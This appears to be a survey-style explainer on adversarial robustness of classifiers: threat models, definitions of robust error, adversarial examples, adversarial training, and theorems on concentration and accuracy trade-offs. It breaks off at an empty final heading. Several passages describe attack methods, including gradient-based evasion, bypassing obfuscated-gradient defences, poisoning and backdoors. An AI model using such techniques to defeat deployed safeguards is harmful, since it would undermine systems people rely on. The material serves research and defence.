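# Which kinds of robustness are achievable for machine learning systems?

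## What does it mean for a learned system to be robust?

Robustness is a machine learning system's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs, training data or surroundings change, whether by accident or because someone wants it to fail. For example, a photograph may be darker than any the system learned from, or a spammer may reword a message until it passes the filter. Much of the theory concerns the narrower case in which training went as planned and someone alters the inputs afterwards.

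Most of that theory is about classifiers, which are functions that assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm picks the classifier from a large family of functions, such as all neural networks of a given shape, to fit a collection of labelled examples. Theorists usually assume that these examples, and the inputs the classifier will receive later, are independent draws from one unknown probability distribution, called the data distribution. The ordinary error of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a new draw. Because this is an average over the data distribution, it can be low even if every typical input has a mislabelled input very close to it, as long as the mislabelled inputs are rarely drawn.

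### Allowed changes and threat models

Any statement about robustness depends on which changes to the input are allowed. The perturbation set of an input x, written U(x), contains all the changed versions of x that an attacker may choose from. For images, researchers mostly define this set by a distance. The most common is the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any coordinate. Under a limit ε on this distance, the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε. A standard limit for small colour images is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or 8 steps out of 256. Euclidean distance (ℓ2) is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Under a limit on this distance, the attacker may make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. For strings of bits, the natural measure is the Hamming distance, which is the number of flipped bits.

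Some applications need a perturbation set of a different shape. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Their perturbation set contained only additions, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file.

The perturbation set is one part of a threat model, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and may change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) grades attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained model's parameters. A gray-box attacker knows the kind of model, collects similar data and trains a substitute to test attacks on. A black-box attacker can do little more than query the model and observe its outputs. The paper also distinguishes evasion, where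 the attacker changes only the inputs at the time of use, from poisoning, where the attacker can also change the training data. A poisoning attacker may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input feature. For language models, the altered input may be text containing hostile instructions.

With U fixed, ordinary error has a direct extension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give it in its current standard form. For a classifier h and a random input x with label y,

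robust error of h = Pr [ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

The attacker searches all of U(x), the allowed versions of x, and the input counts as an error if even one version gets the wrong label. Robust error therefore takes the worst case for each input and averages across inputs. At a robust error of 30%, no allowed change causes an error on the other 70% of inputs. If U(x) contains only x, robust error equals ordinary error, as Montasser (2023) points out in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*.

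### Three definitions that disagree

The formula compares the answer at the changed point with the label of the original point, but other authors compare it with something else. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) groups the literature under three definitions.

| Definition | A changed input z is a failure when | Error of a classifier that matches the truth everywhere |
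|---|---|---|
| Corrupted instance | h(z) differs from the true label of x | Share of inputs from which an allowed change crosses a true boundary |
| Prediction change | h(z) differs from h(x) | The same share |
| Error region | h(z) differs from the true label of z | Zero |

The formula above is the corrupted-instance version. The prediction-change version doesn't use the true label. It measures the boundary volume, which is the probability that a random input lies within a given distance of a point the model labels differently. All three versions agree if small changes never alter the true label and the classifier labels the original input correctly. The first condition nearly holds for tiny changes to the pixels of a clear photograph.

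Corrupted-instance error and error-region error can differ as much as possible. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity, where the label records whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any of those bits changes the true label. A classifier that computes parity perfectly therefore has a corrupted-instance error of 1, because its prediction no longer matches the original label, and an error-region error of 0, because it still matches the true label of the changed input.

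The definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose that the right answer is "yes" whenever five particular bits are all 1, and that the learned rule requires those five and 95 more to be 1. On random bits the rule is wrong about 3% of the time. An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the rule's answer, so the rule looks very robust. But flipping only the zeros among the five, two or three on average, makes "yes" the right answer while the rule still gives "no". Diochnos and colleagues proved general versions of both figures for rules of this type and recommend the error-region definition for that reason.

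The error-region definition is harder to apply in practice because measuring failures requires knowing the correct labels of points nobody has labelled, whereas the corrupted-instance definition needs only the label of the original instance.

The choice of definition also changes what can be proved. Under the error-region definition, Gourdeau and colleagues showed that without assumptions on the data distribution, no nontrivial family of classifiers is robustly learnable from a reasonable number of examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. In their simplest case, the first two bits of every example are equal. The rules "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit" fit such data equally well but disagree once the attacker flips one of those bits, so every learner has high robust error when at least one of these rules is the true one. By contrast, Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that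 under the corrupted-instance definition, for any family that is learnable in the ordinary sense, a learner can come close to the robust error of the family's best member.

All of these definitions depend on whether a harmful change exists. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) argues that existence alone is not enough to show that robustness is impossible, since changes that nobody can find in practice do no damage. It counts robustness on a task as impossible only if an efficient attacker can produce the harmful inputs.

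### How small changes add up

Linear classifiers show how a change too small to notice can reverse an answer. A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, sums the products to get a score, and answers according to the score's sign. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that an attacker who can change each of n coordinates by up to ε has the most effect by changing every coordinate by the full ε, in whichever direction moves the score toward the opposite sign. The score then moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights, so even a small ε can reverse the answer when n is large.

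A weighted sum of 10,000 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 and a weight of plus or minus 1, has variance 10,000 and standard deviation 100. Changing each coordinate by 0.01, one hundredth of its standard deviation, in the direction that raises the sum moves it by 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, a full standard deviation. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and move the sum by about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. With n coordinates, the chosen change moves the sum about √n times as far as a random one.

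Suppose each coordinate averages 0.02 in the direction of its weight for one class and 0.02 against it for the other, with Gaussian noise of variance 1. The scores of the two classes then centre on 200 and −200, and the classifier errs on 2.3% of inputs. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.01 raises the error rate to 16%. A limit of 0.02 raises it to 50%, and a limit of 0.04 to 98%. The classifier gets its accuracy by combining thousands of weak signals, and an attacker can reverse the average signal in each coordinate with a change of just over 0.02.

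Real data behave similarly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by up to 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error to 99%. They conjectured that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they are too close to linear, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats the network as a single linear function around each input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the original and attacked inputs lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the function bends more in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic proves that linearity is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it causes them in deep networks.

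### The discovery of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Biggio and Roli trace the subject to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters with a few wording changes that left the message readable. Lowd and Meek did the same soon afterwards.

Biggio and colleagues extended such attacks to nonlinear classifiers by gradient descent, which computes how the score responds to each feature, takes a small step in the most damaging direction, and repeats. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious PDF past a linear detector. Attackers who had only 100 sample files and a copy of the detector they had built themselves did nearly as well. Against neural networks, the descent at first stalled because their score is almost flat far from the decision boundary, which made the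 networks appear much safer. Once the search also favoured files that resembled legitimate ones, it succeeded against them too.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought adversarial examples to wide attention, and coined the term, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network and image they tried, they found a misclassified version of the image that people could hardly tell from the original. On handwritten digits, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made a network misclassify every image, while the network was still right about half the time under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable. The changes also carried over between models, which is hard to explain as an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the data. Adversarial examples made for one network, scaled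 up to 0.1 per pixel, produced 43% errors in the other, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

### Adversarial training and the broken defences

The most durable defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs. Ordinary training picks parameters θ that make the average loss, a smooth measure of error, small on the training examples. Adversarial training solves a nested problem:

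choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the largest loss at any z in U(x) ].

In practice, for each batch of examples, the programmer runs an attack on the current model and updates the parameters on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Training on these attacks cut their network's error on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving errors of 86% to 90%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) replaced the single step with many small ones, which approximates the inner maximum better. Robust empirical risk minimization, the idealised version of this training, picks the classifier in a family with the fewest robust errors on the training data.

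Most other defences failed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, all designed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven of them deprived the attacker of a usable gradient but left the harmful inputs in place. Some, for example, passed the image through a cleaning step that has no derivative. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, an attacker can run the cleaning step as usual and ignore it when computing the gradient. With this and similar techniques, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Multi-step adversarial training withstood these attacks, but its accuracy was only 47% on a standard set of small photographs with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel. An undefended network reaches 95% on the unaltered images.

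Researchers responded by demanding adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the design of the defence. Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen more published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. As Athalye and colleagues remark, one successful attack refutes a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. No number of experiments can show this.

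### What can stand in the way

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible explanations for this record of failure: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The size of the model and the difficulty of checking it are two further obstacles.

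Under the corrupted-instance definition, no classifier can be robust if inputs with opposite labels have overlapping perturbation sets, because any answer in the overlap is wrong for one of the inputs. Bubeck and colleagues doubted that such overlap explains why image classifiers are vulnerable, since people seem to classify images robustly with few errors.

The amount of data needed for learning depends on the richness of the family of classifiers. Richness is usually measured by the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "yes if x is above a threshold" have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never accept the lower of two points and reject the higher. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. In ordinary learning, the number of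 examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension, and if that dimension is infinite, no amount of data is sufficient in general.

Even with enough data, a robust classifier may need a far larger network than an accurate one, or may take impractically long to find. Bubeck and colleagues constructed an example of the second problem, a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense and can be learned robustly from a modest number of examples, but that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot learn robustly.

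Finally, a model may be robust without anyone being able to confirm it. Robust error depends on every point of U(x), and when inputs are made of real numbers, there are infinitely many points, too many to check one by one. An alternative is to use the Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. The linear score with 10,000 weights of plus or minus 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 100 in Euclidean distance, so if an input scores 200, no change shorter than 2 can reverse the answer. Such an argument is a certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer on a given input.

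Szegedy and colleagues bounded a deep network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the network can amplify a change in its input, by bounding the constant of each layer and multiplying the bounds. For the eight main layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, their bounds range from 2.75 to 11, and the product is roughly 790,000. A small enough product would have ruled out adversarial examples, but one this large doesn't show whether they exist, because the network's true constant may be far lower.

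## Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

The bleakest explanation for so many broken defences is that no robust classifier can exist. In 2018 several groups proved versions of this for inputs that spread widely over a high-dimensional space. Their theorems cover every possible classifier but depend on the inputs being spread out in this way. Later measurements suggest that photographs are distributed very differently.

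### How a few errors come near almost every input

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong, and let E be the set of those inputs. Under the error-region definition, an attacker who can move an input by up to ε succeeds whenever some point of E lies within ε of that input. Robust error is therefore the probability that an input is in E or within ε of it. The shape of E varies between classifiers, but if every set with probability 1% grows to at least 50% when all points within ε of it are added, every classifier with 1% error has a robust error of at least 50%.

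Isoperimetric inequalities identify which sets of a given size grow least when expanded by a small distance in every direction. The oldest concerns the plane, where a disk grows least because it has the shortest boundary for its area. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the Gaussian version, in which the sets that grow least are half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space with probability 1% grows to 50% when its boundary moves by 2.33 standard deviations, regardless of the number of dimensions. By comparison, two random points in 10,000 dimensions are about 141 standard deviations apart. More generally, in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set that is not tiny, a property called concentration of measure.

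The arithmetic is easiest to follow on the Boolean cube, the set of all strings of n bits, with Hamming distance. Harper proved in 1966 that the slowest-growing sets on the cube are Hamming balls, which contain all strings within some number of bit flips of a central string. Diochnos and colleagues applied this result to classifiers of uniformly random strings.

Suppose n = 10,000 and the classifier errs on exactly the strings with at most 4,883 ones, which form a ball centred on the string of all zeros. The number of ones in a random string averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the ball contains about 1% of all strings. Half of all strings have at most 5,000 ones, and an attacker can move any of them into the ball by turning at most 117 ones into zeros. So 117 flips raise the error from 1% to 50%, and another 117 raise it to 99%. Any other error set of the same size grows at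 least as fast.

For large n, the attacker needs about 1.17 × √n flips to reach 50%. That is 1.2% of the input at 10,000 bits but only 0.12% at a million. Making the classifier more accurate helps little. At 10,000 bits, reducing the initial error from 1% to one in a million only roughly doubles the number of flips needed, to about 238. The attack is impossible only if the classifier makes no errors, because then E is empty.

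### Trained networks on two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested whether trained networks behave as the geometry predicts. Their networks had to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. A perfect classifier only has to measure the point's distance from the centre. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere, where the true label cannot change, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

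Among sets of the same size on a sphere, round caps grow the slowest, which limits the average distance to the nearest error. In 500 dimensions, this distance is at most about 0.10 for a classifier with a 1% error rate and about 0.23 for one with an error rate of one in 10 million. Networks of three different designs came close to the limit for their error rates, so rearranging their errors would have barely increased the distance.

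Reducing the error rate to zero did eliminate adversarial examples in a simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. That network learned the task perfectly from an unlimited supply of examples. When trained on only a million examples, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but along most of its 500 axes the ellipsoid extended outside the outer sphere or inside the inner one. Each such axis leads to an error that random testing almost never finds.

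### Extending the argument to other distributions

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) replaced the sphere with a general condition on each class, called a transportation-cost inequality. Under this condition, turning the class's distribution into any other requires moving probability a distance of at most σ × √(2D), where σ is the class's natural noise level and D is the relative entropy, a measure of how much the two distributions differ.

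The proof compares the misclassified members of the class with the safe ones, those with no error within ε. A share s of the class, taken as a distribution, has relative entropy ln(1/s) with respect to the whole class. If 1% of members are misclassified and 1% are safe, the condition puts each group at most 3.03σ from the class as a whole, on average, so the two groups are at most 6.07σ apart on average. But every safe member is more than ε from every error, so once ε reaches 6.07σ, a 1% error rate leaves at most 1% of the class safe. Spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, a change of 6.07σ is only 0.061σ in each.

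Gaussian distributions, uniform distributions on spheres, and many other smooth, single-peaked distributions satisfy the condition. Applying a function with a limited Lipschitz constant to any of these produces another distribution that satisfies it, which could include images from a smooth generator fed with Gaussian noise. But the noise level in the bound grows with the generator's Lipschitz constant, and if that constant is large, the theorem guarantees nothing at small distances. Dohmatob also attacked classifiers of handwritten digits and saw robustness collapse suddenly as the allowed distance grew. This fits the theory, though the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cautions that the digits might not satisfy the condition.

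Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, dropped the assumption that the classifier makes some initial errors. Under the corrupted-instance definition they used, even a perfect classifier fails wherever inputs lie close to the boundary between classes. Suppose a classifier assigns the label "cat" to at most half of a sphere. The other labels then fill at least half, and in high dimensions, enlarging a half-sphere by a small distance ε covers nearly the whole sphere. With 1,000 dimensions, radius 1 and ε = 0.1, less than 0.5% of the sphere is labelled "cat" and lies farther than ε from every other label.

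The proof needs a limit on how densely cats are concentrated to turn this share of the sphere into a share of cats. If no part of the sphere contains cats at more than ten times the uniform density, fewer than 5% of cats are safe. If the density can reach 300 times the uniform density, the theorem does not rule out that all cats are safe.

A similar theorem holds for the cube, where each coordinate is a pixel brightness between 0 and 1. For a class spread evenly over half of the cube, fewer than 1.5% of members are safe from changes of Euclidean length 1. In an image of 3,072 numbers, that is a typical change of 0.018 per number.

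The guarantee is much weaker when the attacker's change to each pixel is limited separately. Consider a classifier whose output depends only on whether the first pixel is brighter than 0.5. On uniformly random images, an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.031 can reverse the output on only 6% of inputs. This classifier can't recognise objects, but it shows that the geometry of the cube alone does not guarantee that adversarial examples are common under this threat model, which is the most widely used.

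The number of dimensions also does not determine whether adversarial examples are avoidable. Shafahi and colleagues considered enlarging images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the distance at which every classifier must fail then grows in exact proportion to the length of the images. The added dimensions contain no new variation, so a good classifier can remove any advantage they give the attacker.

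### When classes fill very little space

Diochnos and colleagues acknowledged that their theorems do not cover the distributions that generate images or voices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, described the sphere result as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robust classification of real images is impossible. A random point in the cube looks like television static, and photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube.

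Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that robustness requires at least one class to be localized, meaning that nearly all its members lie in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, n. (The paper's term is "concentrated", which is easily confused with concentration of measure.) Specifically, if a classifier's robust error is at most δ for changes of Euclidean length ε, at least one class must have all but a fraction δ of its members in a set of volume at most C × exp(−nε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. When the classes are equally common, all of them must be localized in nearly this sense.

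The proof begins with the region that the classifier labels "dog". A dog is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in that region, so the safe dogs lie in the core left after removing a surface layer of thickness ε. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume is near its surface. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing this layer from a region inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the region's volume. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 dimensions, the core is less than one part in 10⁴⁵ of the region, and nearly all dogs must fit into it for the classifier to be robust.

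Localization alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since cats and dogs might occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also required that few members of any class lie within 2ε of the sets that contain the other classes. Under both conditions, a robust classifier exists. It labels everything within ε of the dogs' set as "dog", does the same for the other classes, and fails only on the few inputs where these neighbourhoods overlap.

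One of their examples shows how this avoids the earlier theorems. On a sphere of any dimension, the members of one class lie around a single point, at distances evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The other class fills the rest of the sphere uniformly, so a flat cut at distance 0.1 separates the two. An attacker who can move a point by at most 0.01 can push only a tenth of the first class across the cut and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply because the density of the first class has no upper limit.

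The theorem proves only that a robust classifier exists, not that training will find one. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) points out that when data fill few dimensions of a large space, many directions lead away from the data. A learner can classify the data well while placing its boundary badly in all of those directions.

### Measuring real image sets

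Measurement can partly settle whether concentration explains the failures on real images. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched collections of images for error sets that grow slowly. They could not check every possible set, so they considered only sets built from a limited number of boxes or balls. They proved that the slowest growth within such a family approaches the slowest growth among all sets if the number of shapes and the number of images increase together at suitable rates. In most settings, they found error sets that grew far more slowly than those of the best trained models.

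Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces instead. Half-spaces suit data that vary much more in some directions than in others, because a boundary that cuts across the direction of greatest variation has few points near it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their method found an error set that more than 93% of images cannot reach when each pixel changes by at most 8/255. The previous estimate was about 82%.

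For comparison, one of the most robust networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) resists attacks of this size on 71% of the images. Concentration of measure therefore accounts for at most a small part of that network's failures. Prescott and colleagues did not construct a classifier that reaches 93%, and their result does not show whether any practical method could find one.

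Their measurement also uses the error-region definition, so it doesn't account for images of different classes that lie close together. Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best matching between two distributions, covers this case. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) starts from pairs of inputs, one from each of two classes, whose perturbation sets overlap. Any classifier fails on at least one member of each pair. If 30 of 100 cats can be matched with 30 of 100 dogs, every classifier makes at least 30 errors in 200, or 15%. Matching as many pairs as possible gives the best such bound, which is exact if the classifier can take any form. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related limits from the geometry of the class distributions.

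Prescott and colleagues report that, on image sets with a limit on how much each pixel can change, the matching method gives a lower bound on error close to zero. The sampled images of different classes are too far apart to match. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a sample of thousands of images may contain no close pairs even if the full distribution has many. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that the method had no theorem connecting results on the sample to the full distribution.

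### What happens as images get larger

Standard test images are tiny, which makes it hard to judge the role of dimension. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank three sets of large images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so the number of dimensions varied by a factor of 39 while the subject matter stayed the same. The first set shows vegetable seeds in 15 classes and the second shows food in 30. The third contains AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten generators made each one. For every set and size, the team trained four network designs under each of four conditions, giving 192 networks in total: no defence, JPEG compression of the input, noise removal, and adversarial training.

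They first tested whether the classes are localized, using images 32 to 96 pixels wide. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with its main directions of variation and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), which shrinks exponentially as n grows if λ stays above zero. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, and it also rose for the other two sets. The values are rough because estimating them required at least 30,000 images per class, which the team made from a few hundred or more originals through flipping, cropping and other changes.

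Even so, with λ = 0.80, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees adversarial examples only if the attacker can change a typical pixel by about half of the full brightness range. Real attacks need far less than a tenth of that, so the theorem, though true, cannot explain why they work. However, the box measurements do not show that the classes are well separated, so they do not prove that a robust classifier exists.

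The attacks still became easier as the images grew. For each image set and size, the team took the most robust of its 16 networks and measured the mean squared change per pixel at which 90% of attacks succeeded. From 64 to 400 pixels, that change fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for the generated pictures. Forcing a particular wrong answer, rather than just any, required a mean squared change only two to four times as large on average.

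Part of this decline comes from the unit of measurement. An image 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many pixels as one 64 pixels wide, so the total Euclidean length of the successful changes rose by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. But if the extra pixels had only repeated the old ones, a good classifier could have forced the attacker to make a change 6.25 times as long.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. A simple construction suggests it is the networks. A classifier could average each 400-pixel image down to 64 pixels and pass the result to the 64-pixel network. Averaging does not increase the mean squared change, so the attacker would need roughly as large a change per pixel as before. This classifier would give up the accuracy that fine detail provides but avoid most of the loss in robustness, so that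 loss need not affect every classifier. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also attributes part of the problem to the networks, since it concerns convolutional networks, the standard design for images, with random weights.

Salvatore and colleagues compared the region of image space that photographs of a class occupy with the region that a network assigns to that class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence, and repeated this many times. They counted the directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. For an undefended network on CIFAR-10, the count was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to almost every image,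 so the region assigned to cats also comes close to photographs of dogs.

Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower counts, but even the most robust had a count of about 250. The correlation does not establish which causes which. Because every search starts from noise, the count partly reflects how little the noise has to change before the network is confident. Still, the finding fits the theorem of Pal and colleagues that robust classification requires assigning the inputs of each class to small, separate regions. Trained networks instead assign "cat" to regions that contain almost no cats.

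### The evidence from human vision

Human vision seems to show that robust image classification is possible. Pal and colleagues describe it as very good, though imperfect, at resisting small changes, and Salvatore and colleagues write that neural networks are far less robust.

The comparison between people and neural networks is biased in favor of people. People supply the labels that count as correct, so they agree with those labels partly by definition. Attackers can also compute exactly how a network's score responds to each pixel. Nobody can do this for a brain, so experimenters have to design changes against networks and then test those changes on people. Changes designed against one network tend to work less well even on another network.

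Even these indirect attacks influence people. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people saw images for less than a tenth of a second. The images had been altered to fool a group of neural networks, and the changes pushed people's answers toward the wrong class. Diochnos and colleagues remark that the images were confusing enough for "I do not know" to be a plausible answer. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments without the time limit. People saw two altered versions of a photograph and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed a cat. They chose the version altered toward "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps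 out of 256.

Slightly preferring one image over another is very different from calling a dog a cat, and neither experiment showed that small changes make people mislabel clear photographs when they have time to look. Human vision is therefore good evidence that robustness to such changes is possible. It isn't proof, because no one has searched for the changes most likely to fool a person. Certificates do prove robustness to changes within a small distance, and Pal and colleagues cite certified classifiers with useful guarantees for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of ordinary photographs).

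## Must a robust model be less accurate?

A robust classifier for photographs, if one exists, might make more mistakes on unaltered photographs than a fragile one does. Trained networks show this pattern. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) reports that an adversarially trained network classifies 87% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for an undefended one. Theorems show that for some data distributions, any classifier must give up accuracy to gain robustness. In other cases the loss comes from too little data, too simple a family of classifiers or a poor training method, and better engineering could remove it.

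### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and the opposite label otherwise. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

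When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that predicts the sign of the weak features' average is accurate but fragile, like the linear classifier with 10,000 weak signals described earlier. It is right 99.9% of the time on unaltered inputs, but only 0.1% of the time against an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate with or without the attacker, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn 1 into −1.

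No classifier can have both advantages. Suppose the attacker lowers every weak feature of a positive input by 0.06 and leaves the reliable feature alone. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of an unaltered negative. Among inputs with such weak features and a reliable feature of +1, attacked positives are 19 times as common as unaltered negatives, because the reliable feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong. A classifier that labels these inputs positive gets the attacked positives right and the unaltered negatives wrong. Each percentage point of ordinary error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy (100% minus robust error). A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

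This limit holds for any amount of data and any type of classifier, but it depends on counting the original label as correct after the attack. In unaltered data, an input whose weak features average −0.03 is almost certainly a negative, even if its reliable feature is +1, so one could argue that the attacker has changed the true label.

### The exact answer for two Gaussian classes

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) finds the most robust classifier for a simpler task. Each class is a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction. The two centres are 2m apart, and the attacker can move an input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, which is less than m.

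The best classifier has a flat boundary. To prove this, Dobriban and colleagues start with any classifier and replace the region where it misclassifies positives with a half-space of the same probability, the shape that grows least under attack. They do the same for negatives. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best test for telling two distributions apart, the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. Trimming their overlap gives a classifier with a flat boundary and no more ordinary or robust error than the original.

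Against a flat boundary, the attacker does best by moving inputs straight toward it, which has the same effect as moving both centres closer by ε. The robust problem is therefore an ordinary one with m − ε in place of m. Its best boundary lies at a distance of

q / (2(m − ε))

from the midpoint, on the side of the rarer class, where q is the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes of the classes. If the classes are equally common, q is zero, the boundary stays at the midpoint for every ε, and there is no trade-off. If one class is rarer, the boundary moves toward it as ε grows. The attacker makes the features less informative, so the best classifier relies more on which class is common.

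In an example of theirs, 20% of inputs are positive, m is 1 and ε is 0.5. The formula gives these results:

| Boundary chosen to minimise | Distance from midpoint | Ordinary error | Robust error | Unaltered positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.69 | 11.2% | 20.8% | 38% |
| Robust error | 1.39 | 13.7% | 18.6% | 65% |

Overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, but the entire drop comes from the rare class. This matters if the rare class is, for example, a disease.

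Even with equal class sizes, there can be a trade-off when the attacker can change every coordinate separately by up to ε. The most robust linear classifier then gives no weight to coordinates whose class average is no larger than ε. Suppose the average is 2 in one coordinate and 0.02 in 10,000 others, and ε is 0.02. Dropping the weak coordinates lowers robust error from 8% to 2.4% but raises ordinary error from 0.2% to 2.3%. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in special cases, adversarial training on a family of Gaussian tasks loses a fixed amount of accuracy even with unlimited data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) examines a separate question, whether accuracy and robustness conflict when the inputs as a whole follow one Gaussian.

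This kind of trade-off can be tiny when ε is small. In the example with 20% positives, an ε of 0.01 would move the boundary by only 0.007. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proved a general version for classifiers that can take any form. If the most accurate boundary is smooth and the class densities change steadily across it, the most robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of it. If the most accurate boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε. These results bound the distance between the boundaries, not the difference in error. The constants typically grow with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee may be weak for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

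### Splitting robust error in two

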